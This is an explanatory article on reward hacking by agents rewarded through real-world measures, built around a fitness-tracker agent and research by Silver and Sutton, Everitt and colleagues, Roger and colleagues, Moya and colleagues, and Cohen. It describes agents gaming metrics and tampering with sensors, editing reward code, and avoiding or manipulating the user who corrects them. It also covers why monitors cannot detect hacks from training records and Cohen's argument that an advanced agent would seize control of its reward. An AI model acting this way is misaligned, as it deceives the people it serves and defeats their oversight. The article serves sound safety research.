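# Reward hacking in agents rewarded by real-world outcomes

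## What does it mean to reward an agent by real-world outcomes?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its training score without doing what the people who set the task wanted. For example, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, notes that language models have altered tests so that their code passes. The score in such a case comes from an artificial exercise. Some researchers now propose to train AI agents on measured consequences in the world instead, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam result, a company's sales, or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Such an agent might act over weeks or months and receive a reward when these figures improve. The figures still reach the training process through a sensor, a program or a person's report, so an agent could improve them without improving what they measure.

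### How reinforcement learning works

These proposals use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the position on a chessboard or yesterday's step count. It takes an action, such as a chess move or a message to the user, and then receives a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In a language model, the policy is the neural network, which assigns a probability to each possible action.

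The agent tries various actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy network so that actions followed by high reward become more probable in similar situations. Nobody has to tell the agent which action was correct, so the designers can set tasks that they could not solve themselves. But the algorithm strengthens whatever actions came before a high reward, regardless of why the reward was high.

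Many actions pay off late. The agent therefore learns to increase a sum of rewards over time, which the field calls the return. The usual formula gives later rewards less weight:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Suppose a fitness agent receives one reward a day. A reward on the thirtieth day counts for about 5 percent of its full value if γ is 0.9, and about 75 percent if γ is 0.99. Training with γ at 0.9 will rarely favour a rest day that lowers the step count now but prevents an injury next month.

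### Where the reward comes from

Chatbot developers have relied heavily on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions serve as the reward. A rater scores health advice right after reading it, long before anyone could know whether it worked.

A proxy task is an artificial task that stands in for the work that matters, such as a game with a score, a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming exercise with hidden tests. A program called the verifier replaces the rater and decides whether a result counts as success. In other settings, the verifier can be a model or a person. Developers can easily run automatic checks millions of times, but the checks need constant repair. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 repositories of training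 environments during one reinforcement learning run. Some environments contained broken tasks, and others leaked the answer. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the correct solution through the project's version history.

A grounded reward depends on what happens in the world after the agent acts. For example, a health agent is rewarded when its user's resting heart rate falls, and a language tutor when its student does well in an exam. Human feedback can also be a grounded reward if the person gives it after seeing the result. Someone who bakes a cake from the agent's recipe, eats it and says it is tasty is giving a grounded reward, while someone who scores the recipe after only reading it is guessing how the cake would turn out.

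### Silver and Sutton's proposal

The cake example comes from David Silver and Richard Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which argues for training agents mainly on grounded rewards. Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, including the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a pioneer of the field and a Turing Award winner. Their preprint builds on Sutton's 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton credited the largest advances in AI to learning and search on ever more computing power, and gave little credit to knowledge built in by hand.

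Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings cap an agent's performance at the limit of the raters' understanding, which they call "an impenetrable ceiling". A rater scores an action by what the rater expects it to do, and training makes highly scored actions more common. A better strategy that raters undervalue gets a low score and becomes rarer, however well it would have worked. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that were new to human players. They also imagine an agent trained on the expert answers of 300 years ago. It might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and it would have needed experimental results to get further.

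The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. Raters can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced, so the limit may lie well above their own ability. The preprint is an essay and reports no new experiment that would measure the difference. Its best examples also come from unusually well-defined problems. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more, used a system that checks each proof mechanically. In such cases, what the verifier checks is nearly the same as what the designers want. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this type did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

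For the open-ended ones, they expect plenty of signals, including profit, sales, cost, exam results, health metrics, climate metrics, crop yields, energy consumption, income, likes, visits, hunger and pain. An agent meant to reduce global warming, for example, might be rewarded based on observed carbon dioxide levels. Some of these signals, such as pain, are close to things people care about for their own sake, while likes and visits are several steps removed. They also suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material could learn from the tensile strength calculated by a materials simulator. This example does not fit the definition well, because a simulator stands in for the world and a reward from it has more in common with a proxy task.

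Silver and Sutton expect an agent's reward to depend on the goal its user names. A neural network would select and combine signals to suit that goal, and the user's later feedback would adjust the combination. They also mention the argument that even a single signal, optimised very effectively, could produce broad intelligence, because reaching a simple goal in a complicated world takes many different skills.

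The proposal would also lengthen the period over which an agent learns. A chatbot typically works in short episodes, answering a question and carrying little over to the next exchange. Silver and Sutton want agents to have continuous streams of experience that last for months or years. A health agent would follow sleep, activity and diet over many months and change its advice as trends appeared. A single step might bring no benefit at first, or even do harm, and still contribute to the result. Long streams give consequences time to show up in the measurements, but they also give people fewer opportunities to step in, as Silver and Sutton concede.

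### Systems that learn this way in 2026

Both men have since moved to companies that pursue the idea. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reported in January that Silver was leaving to start Ineffable Intelligence. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, the company trains agents from an environment, without human data. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with Javed, his former student, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. These accounts describe what the companies intend to do. An environment can be a simulator, so an agent can learn from experience without learning from real outcomes.

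Some narrower systems are already rewarded by real-world outcomes. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has trained models on the reactions of its live users. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's 2024 trial with users of its Fitbit activity trackers. The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups. One group received no extra messages, one received a randomly chosen message each day to encourage exercise, and one received messages that a fixed rule selected based on a survey of the person's obstacles to exercise. For the fourth group, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose each day among twelve options (six themes, in the morning or the afternoon). Its reward was the relative change in the user's steps over the 24 hours after the message, and the researchers retrained it every week on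 all the data gathered so far.

The analysis covered 7,711 participants. In the first month, the fourth group's daily step count rose by 296 steps more than that of the group without messages, and it also rose significantly more than in the other two groups. In the second month, the lead over the group without messages was 210 steps. The leads over the groups with random messages (147 steps) and fixed rules (135 steps) were no longer statistically significant, and the trial had set out to test both comparisons. So a grounded reward can train a working system on thousands of people, with a modest effect. The algorithm was far simpler than the agents in Silver and Sutton's preprint, since it picked from a library of prepared messages and looked only one day ahead.

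### Outcome, measure and reward

Silver and Sutton have a more ambitious fitness agent in mind. The user asks it to improve her fitness, and the reward is a function of her heart rate, her sleep and the steps she takes. It helps to keep apart three things that are easy to run together. The intended outcome is the state of the world that the user wants, which is to be fitter. The measure is the recorded quantity that stands for this outcome, here the heart rate, hours of sleep and steps in the tracker's log. The reward is the number that a program computes from the measure and that training pushes the agent to increase. A simple version might be:

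reward = a × (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (steps taken)

Somebody has to choose a, b and c, and fitness itself appears nowhere in the formula. It can influence the agent only through a chain of five links:

world → sensor → data processing → reward → update

The world is the user's body and what she does with it. The sensor is the tracker on her wrist, and its accuracy depends on what it measures. *Reliability and Validity of Commercially Available Wearable Devices*, a review of 158 publications, found that several leading brands counted steps accurately in the laboratory, that heart rate measurements were more variable, and that no brand measured energy expenditure accurately. *Keeping Pace with Wearables*, which pooled 24 systematic reviews, gives a heart rate error of about 3 percent in either direction, depending on skin tone, exercise intensity and the device.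 Sleep tracking is harder to judge. Earlier studies found that trackers often overestimated sleep, while *Evaluating the Validity of Current Mainstream Wearable Devices in Fitness Tracking* found an average error of 11 percent and described that as rather accurate. On a seven-hour night, that is about 45 minutes.

Data processing turns the raw readings into a usable record, and it involves judgement. When Lee and colleagues analysed their results, they left out anyone who had fewer than seven days of at least 500 steps in any month, on the assumption that a lower count meant that the person had not worn the tracker for much of the day. The reward link then applies a formula to the record. In their trial it was

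r = (y − y₀) / y₀

where y is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message and y₀ is the same person's average before the study, for that time of day and type of day. A user who averaged 5,600 steps and then walked 6,160 produced a reward of 0.10. In the update, the last link, the training algorithm made messages with higher expected rewards more likely. By then a brisk walk and a miscounted bus ride look the same if they add the same number of steps.

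Reward hacking, in these terms, means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the intended outcome. Definitions in the literature agree on this core. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that exploits gaps in its evaluation to score highly without fulfilling the objectives of the people it works for. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that such an agent is often optimising the objective exactly as specified, and that its behaviour exposes a mismatch between the specification and the intention. It adds that designers can either change what they reward or fix the environment to remove the shortcut. The Avalon team could fix environments because it had access to their code. A fitness agent's environment includes the user's home, habits and wrist, which developers cannot change, so they are mainly limited to fixing the sensor, the processing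 and the formula.

A grounded reward removes the rater's prejudgement, but it may not remove the gap between the measure and the intended outcome. Silver and Sutton's argument about the ceiling does not settle whether it does, because it compares a guess made before the event with a record made after it, and the record can have its own errors and omissions. The Fitbit trial cannot settle this either, because its primary outcome was a step count from the same trackers that supplied the reward.

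## How can an agent earn reward without producing the outcome?

An agent can raise its reward by acting on any step between the world and the reward. The fitness agent could get its user to behave in ways that raise the measures without making her fitter. It could interfere with the tracker, so that the log no longer matches what her body did. It could alter the formula or its output. It could also influence the user, whose feedback helps determine what the formula rewards. Only the first of these is gaming, which exploits what the measuring process fails to capture without changing the process. The others are tampering, which changes the measuring process, including the people who give feedback.

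### Gaming an untouched measure

An agent can game its reward because steps paced around the kitchen at midnight count as much as steps on a brisk walk, even though the user loses sleep. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton, describes an extreme version in which a powerful agent forces the user into endless cardio training on pain of death. The tracker's log is accurate, but the reward formula has no term for her freedom. The agent might also drug her, if the tracker counts drugged sleep as sleep. These are thought experiments about agents far more capable than the one in the Fitbit trial, but an agent that can only send messages could still game its reward by urging her to walk on a sprained ankle.

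An agent can sometimes exploit the formula that computes its reward. In the Fitbit trial, Lee and colleagues compared each user's steps with her average before the study, which the algorithm could not influence. Suppose they had used her average from the previous week instead. A user who walks 5,600 steps every day would then earn the agent a reward of zero. If the agent neglects her for a week and she slips to 4,000 steps a day, the daily reward is (4,000 − 5,600) / 5,600, or −0.29. When she returns to 5,600 the week after, it is (5,600 − 4,000) / 4,000, or +0.40. The agent's total reward over the two weeks is positive, although she has walked less than if she had kept to 5,600 steps a day. Whether training would favour this depends on the discount factor γ. At 0.99 per day, the later gain outweighs the earlier loss, but at 0.9 it does not.

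### Causal influence diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent could gain from tampering. Each node in a diagram stands for a variable. A square node is a decision by the agent, such as which message to send today. A diamond is a quantity that the agent maximises, here the reward. A round node is any other variable, such as the state of the user's body. A solid arrow from one variable to another means that the first can influence the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so each time step has its own nodes.

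In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent's action A₁ helps to determine the next state of the world, S₂, and the reward R₂ depends on that state:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a small map of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The map contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and the agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, so the reward at each step is

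R = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area)

Here the agent can affect its reward only by moving the rocks and diamonds. If the designers had chosen a worse formula, the agent could have gamed it the same way, because gaming also works by changing the state of the world. Tampering requires the agent to affect the reward another way, through the sensor, the reward code or the person who gives feedback.

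An instrumental goal is a means to something else. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Both conditions can hold for a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If no such path runs through the sensor, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the sensor, however capable it is. If a path does run through the sensor, tampering may increase the reward, but the influence could be too weak to matter, or the reward could already be at its maximum whatever the agent does. The diagram also doesn't show whether a particular agent would ever discover the opportunity.

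An agent can tamper with its reward when it acts in the same environment that computes the reward. A Go program normally can't do this, because no move on the board can affect the code that decides who won. A grounded reward gives the fitness agent an opportunity to tamper, because the tracker, the phone and the user that its reward depends on are all part of the world it acts in.

### Changing what the sensor records

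The reward function usually receives only an observation of the world, such as a camera image or a step log. Everitt and colleagues write this as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

where Oₜ is the observation at time t and Θᴼₜ describes how observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task. For the fitness agent, Θᴼ would describe how the user's steps become logged steps. Some variation is acceptable. A tracker may miss steps while she pushes a pram, for instance. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes Θᴼ outside the range that the designers intended. The diagram then contains two routes to the reward:

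A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂ (through the task)

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ (through the sensor)

In the gridworld for this problem, the agent sees only four cells, above and to the right of it. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. One cell adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, as if it had taped pictures to its camera lens, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent can get the highest reward without moving a real diamond, by visiting the fake-diamond cell until all four visible cells show a diamond and then walking to the goal area.

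Byrnes gives an equivalent example in which the fitness agent could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. The tracker works as before, but the step count now rises while the user sits on the sofa. This is why the definition of Θᴼ refers to the features that matter for the task. A camera with a photograph in front of it still records what is in front of it, but the relation between the image and the diamonds has changed.

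An agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to choose its actions. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function use separate observations. For example, suppose a fitness agent plans from the user's messages and calendar, but its reward comes from the user's fitness tracker. The agent could fake activity by putting the tracker on a paint shaker without losing any information it needs for planning.

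### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider an agent with complete control over its inputs. They imagine a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent and runs any program that the agent writes for it. If the world sends the observation oᵉ and the agent's program is d, the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

At first, d changes nothing. If a fitness agent could edit the phone app that relays the tracker's readings, it would have something close to a delusion box.

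Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected value. The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it would program the box to set the reward to 1 at every step.

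The argument depends on how confident the agent is that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it assigns to this, and r̄ the reward that it expects if it does not use the box. Using the box is worth at least p, because it brings a reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

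p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent expects 0.5 without the box, the threshold is about 67 percent. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91 percent. So an agent that already does well at its task may need to be more certain before it switches, but as long as r̄ is below 1, enough certainty will make it switch.

The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as early as possible and judges success by its observations, so it would have the box produce observations that satisfy the goal if that is quicker than achieving the goal. The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next input, so it would have the box produce a predictable sequence. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn as much as it can about its environment and gains nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal agent of this kind would not use the box consistently.

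The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace all their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still see the world accurately and act competently in it. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, an optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact, because its reward is fixed at the maximum and only a change to its code could lower it.

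Most of this reasoning is informal and concerns agents that no computer could run. It assumes that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists, and that it chooses actions by calculating expected reward. A trained policy network may not meet either condition. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for the real world, though such an agent would have no particular reason to improve anyone's fitness. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead proposes defining the agent's utility on its model of the world, which requires an accurate model.

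### Changing the reward code or its stored value

An agent can also leave the sensor alone and change the calculation. Everitt and colleagues write the reward as

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ)

where Θᴿₜ is the reward function in use at time t. This may differ from the reward function that the designers have in mind. For the fitness agent, Θᴿ would consist of the weights a, b and c for heart rate, sleep and steps. If an action can change the weights, the diagram gains the path A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂. The user benefits from changes to S₂, which includes her body, and gets nothing from a change to Θᴿ₂, but the reward can rise either way.

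Another version of the gridworld shows the result. Two numbers set the reward for each diamond and each rock in the goal area. Two cells on the map switch these numbers between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. A further cell represents the user, who sets the numbers to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, whenever the agent visits her. At the start the numbers are the wrong way round, so rocks earn reward. The designers hope that the agent will pass the user, receive the correction and then collect diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that an optimal standard agent will instead set both numbers to +1 and collect everything. If there is one diamond and one rock to collect, the options are:

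| What the agent does | Per diamond | Per rock | Brings to the goal area | Reward received | Reward intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user | −1 | +1 | The rock | 1 | −1 |
| Switches the diamond number itself | +1 | +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |

On a map with more rocks than diamonds, avoiding the user would also bring more reward than visiting her.

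A fitness agent with write access to the server could multiply c by ten, or skip the formula and overwrite the stored reward. The step log would still be accurate. Researchers sometimes call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, and forgot to eat and sleep. Some versions of the game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly.

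### Influencing the people whose feedback sets the reward

An agent in the gridworld can avoid the user, who would correct it, without ever touching the reward code. Everitt and colleagues still count this as tampering, because the user assumes that certain conditions will hold, including that the agent does not walk around her, and an agent that breaks these conditions prevents the reward function from becoming the intended one. They call interfering with how people train or update the reward function "feedback tampering".

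If the user's satisfaction adjusts the weights, as Silver and Sutton propose, the diagram gains a path from the agent's action through her feedback and the weights to the reward. Byrnes points out that an agent could force her to give positive feedback or, if its job is to teach her Spanish, bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. An ordinary app could use milder methods that leave her feedback sincere, such as asking for ratings only after good days, or persuading her that steps are the best sign of fitness so that she asks for them to count more.

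Persuasion is hard to classify, because a good coach also changes what people think. If the agent explains that resting heart rate is a better measure of fitness than step count, it influences her feedback by informing her. If it convinces her of something false because the false belief leads to higher rewards, it has corrupted the feedback. An observer who sees only the ratings cannot tell these cases apart. Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more likes. If that is true, and the intended task is to offer useful content, existing systems tamper with their reward process.

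### Borderline cases

The paint shaker counts as gaming if the measuring process is just the tracker, since nobody has altered it, and as tampering if the measuring process is a tracker on the user's wrist. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) traces this ambiguity to how developers describe the reward on paper. Under the paper's definitions, an agent games its reward if it does something bad that the description would reward, and tampers if the training algorithm receives a high reward when the description would give a low one.

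Their example is an agent that has to keep a diamond in a vault and fakes the evidence that it is still there. Faking the evidence counts as gaming the reward if the developers wrote that the agent earns a point when a diamond appears to be in the vault, and as tampering if they wrote that it earns a point when a diamond is in the vault. For the fitness agent, the two descriptions would be "steps in the log" and "steps the user takes".

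Everitt and colleagues classify input tampering as a form of reward tampering, but they also call it a variety of gaming because the reward function works as written and receives false input. They add that a standard model of an agent and its environment doesn't mark any part as the reward function. In the gridworld, the cells that switch the numbers are ordinary cells until somebody decides what they represent. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what counts as part of the measuring process and what the agent may do to it.

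A single deception can also combine gaming and tampering. Roger and colleagues built a dataset of short programs in which a robber may steal a diamond from a vault. Three checks test whether anything in the vault shines like a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program the diamond is gone, but a rock of equal hardness passes the hardness check, and altered code makes the other two checks pass. Roger and colleagues call all of this measurement tampering. However, the hardness check works properly and can't distinguish the rock from a diamond, so that part is gaming if tampering is defined as changing the measuring process.

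### Why the distinction matters for remedies

Gaming and tampering require different fixes. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that operates a power plant and, instead of generating electricity, might buy it and resell it or hack the meters. If the reward depends on electricity sold, resale is gaming. The meters are already accurate, so the designers would have to change the measure, for instance by subtracting purchases, rather than make the meters more secure. Hacking the meters is tampering, and a new formula would still use the false readings. The designers would have to protect the meters or add others that the system cannot reach.

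For the fitness agent, designers could add a measure of injuries to discourage overtraining. To detect steps faked with the paint shaker, they could compare the step count with data from a second device on the user, which would show her resting pulse during an apparent ten-mile run. Roger and colleagues suggest that failed tampering often leaves such contradictions, for example when an agent hacks one of two cameras, and that this could make tampering easier to detect, though they call the idea quite speculative. Gaming may leave no contradictions, because every sensor may be accurate.

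The right defence against tampering depends on what the agent tampers with. In principle, a reward function that considers the agent's whole history of actions could withhold reward from an agent that tampers with a sensor. Everitt and colleagues point out that this does not generally work against an agent that replaces the reward function, because the original function then no longer determines the reward. Designers therefore have to prevent the replacement, for instance by denying the agent write access. Securing the server does not stop an agent from influencing the user, so designers may need judgements from people the agent has not had a chance to persuade.

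Everitt and colleagues also propose agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper, but they acknowledge that these designs do not settle how to specify a good reward function. For example, a fitness agent that never interfered with the tracker, the reward formula or its user's opinions could still earn reward for steps its user takes around the kitchen at midnight, even if they do little for the user's fitness.

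## Why can more feedback from the world leave the gap open?

A fitness agent that learns from its user for months receives far more feedback than any rater could give it, but the extra feedback reduces only some of the mistakes in its reward. Random error shrinks as the agent averages over more days, because readings that are too high on some days offset readings that are too low on others. Systematic error remains because it pushes readings the same way every time.

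### Random and systematic error

Suppose the agent compares two plans. Under Plan A, the user wears her tracker and takes 8,000 steps a day, and the average reading is also 8,000. Under Plan B, she puts the tracker on a machine that shakes it. She takes only 2,000 steps a day, but the average reading is 12,000. Each day's reading is

reading = real steps + systematic error + random error

The systematic error is zero under Plan A and 10,000 steps under Plan B. The random error has a standard deviation of 1,000 steps under both plans, so daily readings typically fall about 1,000 steps from their average.

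The agent tries each plan for n days and compares the average readings. Plan B should lead by 4,000 steps. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

1,000 × √(2/n)

After one day of each plan, the standard error is about 1,414 steps. Plan B's expected lead is 2.8 standard errors, so Plan A would come out ahead by luck only about once in 400 comparisons. After 100 days of each, the standard error falls to 141 steps and the lead is 28 standard errors. The extra data has made the agent more confident in Plan B, even though the user walks only a quarter as much under it as under Plan A.

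The agent's estimate of her real activity hardly improves either. If it estimates her steps from the average reading under Plan B, the typical error after n days is √(10,000² + 1,000²/n). That is about 10,050 steps after one day and just over 10,000 after 100 days. Data from a thousand users would not help if they all put their trackers on the same kind of machine.

A systematic error is harmless if it stays the same whatever the agent does. If the tracker added 500 steps a day under both plans, the difference between the plans would not change, so the agent would rank them as before. An error that depends on what the agent does can change the ranking.

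### The corrupted-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examined when an agent can learn what its designers want from rewards that may be wrong in this way. Their model has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for moving from one state to another. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), a number between 0 and 1 that the designers want the agent to maximise. The agent sees only the observed reward

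R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where Cₛ is the corruption function for that state. If the tracker is on the user's wrist and works, Cₛ changes nothing. If we divide step counts by 12,000 to fit the scale, Plan B's corruption function turns a true reward of 0.17 into an observed reward of 1. The basic model contains no random error at all, since a state gives the same observed reward every time.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is the true reward the best policy for the agent's environment would collect over t steps minus the true reward the agent collects. The agent knows only that its environment belongs to some class. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across the environments in that class.

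Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the true reward function and the corruption function could each be any function. Then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. This bound applies to every method of learning from observed rewards, however long it runs.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. In the mirror, the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. For the two fitness plans, the pair looks like this:

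| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading in both worlds | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Real steps in the original world | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Real steps in the mirror world | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The agent receives identical readings in both worlds, so it behaves identically in both. Compared with the better plan, the user loses 6,000 steps a day in the original world if the agent always chooses Plan B, and 6,000 a day in the mirror world if it always chooses Plan A. If the agent alternates between the plans, she loses an average of 3,000 a day in each world, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

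To prove the theorem in general, let G be the total true reward that a policy collects in the original environment, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect there. The policy's regret is M − G. In the mirror environment it collects t − G, while the best policy collects t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is also the regret of the worst policy, choosing the environment where this regret is largest gives the theorem.

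Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because a model that permits every kind of corruption removes any link between observed and true rewards. People can dismiss the mirror world because they know what a shaking machine does to a tracker. The theorem shows that this knowledge must come from something other than the rewards.

The paper then assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. It also considers a more careful agent, which treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and tries to maximise the true reward. For almost any prior beliefs this agent might hold, there are still environments in which it does nearly as badly as possible. If 100 states might be corrupt and at most two are, its long-run regret can be 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. After exploring,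 the agent settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, and nothing in its data can reveal that this state is corrupt. This worst case gives little indication of how often such failures happen, although an agent that optimises strongly will tend to find inflated rewards more often than it would by chance.

### What developers can learn from the training record

Developers who watch the training might hope to notice what the agent cannot. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove limits on this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for language models trained with a verifier. They assume that the verifier stays fixed during training and accepts every correct response, but also accepts some wrong ones. They call these accepted wrong responses hacks. Their hypothetical monitor sees every prompt, response and verifier decision, as well as the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but has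 no other information about which responses are correct.

Their proofs resemble the mirror argument. Training depends only on the verifier's decisions, so it would produce the same record whether every accepted response were correct or some were hacks. Any monitor that relies on the record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases, so the alarm can't distinguish them. Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help to find them, because for any accepted response, a monitor's label will be wrong at least half the time under at least one assignment of correct answers that fits the record.

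Developers also cannot use the record to steer training safely. Moya and colleagues show that a controller that adjusts the training updates cannot guarantee that it will reduce hacks without also making correct responses rarer. Two assignments can swap which accepted responses are correct and which are hacks, so an adjustment that suppresses hacks under one assignment suppresses correct responses under the other. More decisions from the same verifier do not resolve this conflict. A person who spots a bug in an accepted program is not bound by this limit, because she adds knowledge about correctness that the verifier did not supply.

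The average reward can therefore rise while the share of correct responses falls. If the verifier accepts a share p of the responses and a share q of those are hacks, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 60 to 90 percent during training while q rises from 30 to 60 percent. The average reward goes up by half, but correct responses fall from 42 to 36 percent. Hacks can also reinforce themselves, because they influence each training update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

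Whether this happens depends on how common hacks are at the start. Moya and colleagues simulated simple one-step tasks with different initial shares of hacks. When hacks made up 10 percent of accepted responses at the start, both reward and correctness improved. At 30 percent, correctness improved at first and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. An imperfect verifier can still be useful, but developers cannot tell from its decisions alone which of these cases they are in.

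### Two explanations for the same rewards

An agent that acts in the world can run experiments, which a passive monitor cannot. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would run such an experiment, and that the result would lead it towards tampering.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account by Cohen and Hutter, explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box's number is assumed to be always right, which removes the problem of choosing a good measure. The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so either could explain the reward.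 Cohen calls these explanations the distal and the proximal model, respectively. For the fitness agent, they would be "reward comes from the steps she takes" and "reward comes from the steps in the log".

Bayes' rule shows why ordinary experience cannot decide between them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under the log model ÷ probability of the data under the steps model)

As long as nothing has come between the user and the log, both models predict the same data. The fraction is 1, so the odds don't change, whether the agent collects data for ten days or ten years. The agent can separate the models only by creating a situation in which their predictions differ, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the number on the paper. This new feedback is accurate, and the agent learns from it that its reward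 depends on the recorded number.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out the six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
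4. Experiments that separate the two models cost it little.
5. An agent with enough different actions available could probably gain the power to control its reward permanently.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tests the models and then pursues the recorded number. The other two support the much stronger conclusion that such an agent would seize the world's energy to protect its camera from any interference. The argument for reward hacking does not depend on that conclusion, although the agent must still have some practical way to change the record.

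Suppose honest coaching earns the agent a reward of 0.7 a day, and the agent gives the log model a 10 percent chance of being right. It can test the model by putting the tracker on a machine for a day, which would earn 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward for that day is 0.1, which is 0.6 less than coaching would earn. If the test succeeds, the agent gains an extra 0.3 on every later day, which is worth 0.03 a day in expectation. These expected gains take 20 days to make up for the loss, so an agent that plans months ahead would run the test, but one that plans five days ahead would not. If the agent gave the log model only a 0.1 percent chance, making up for the loss would take more than six years.

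Critics can dispute several of these assumptions, and Cohen accepts some exceptions. He grants that a system for a narrow task may repeat whatever earned reward in training without forming a hypothesis about why. But he argues that many economically valuable tasks require an agent to work out what earns reward as it goes. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first attempts at each game to guess what earns reward and test those guesses.

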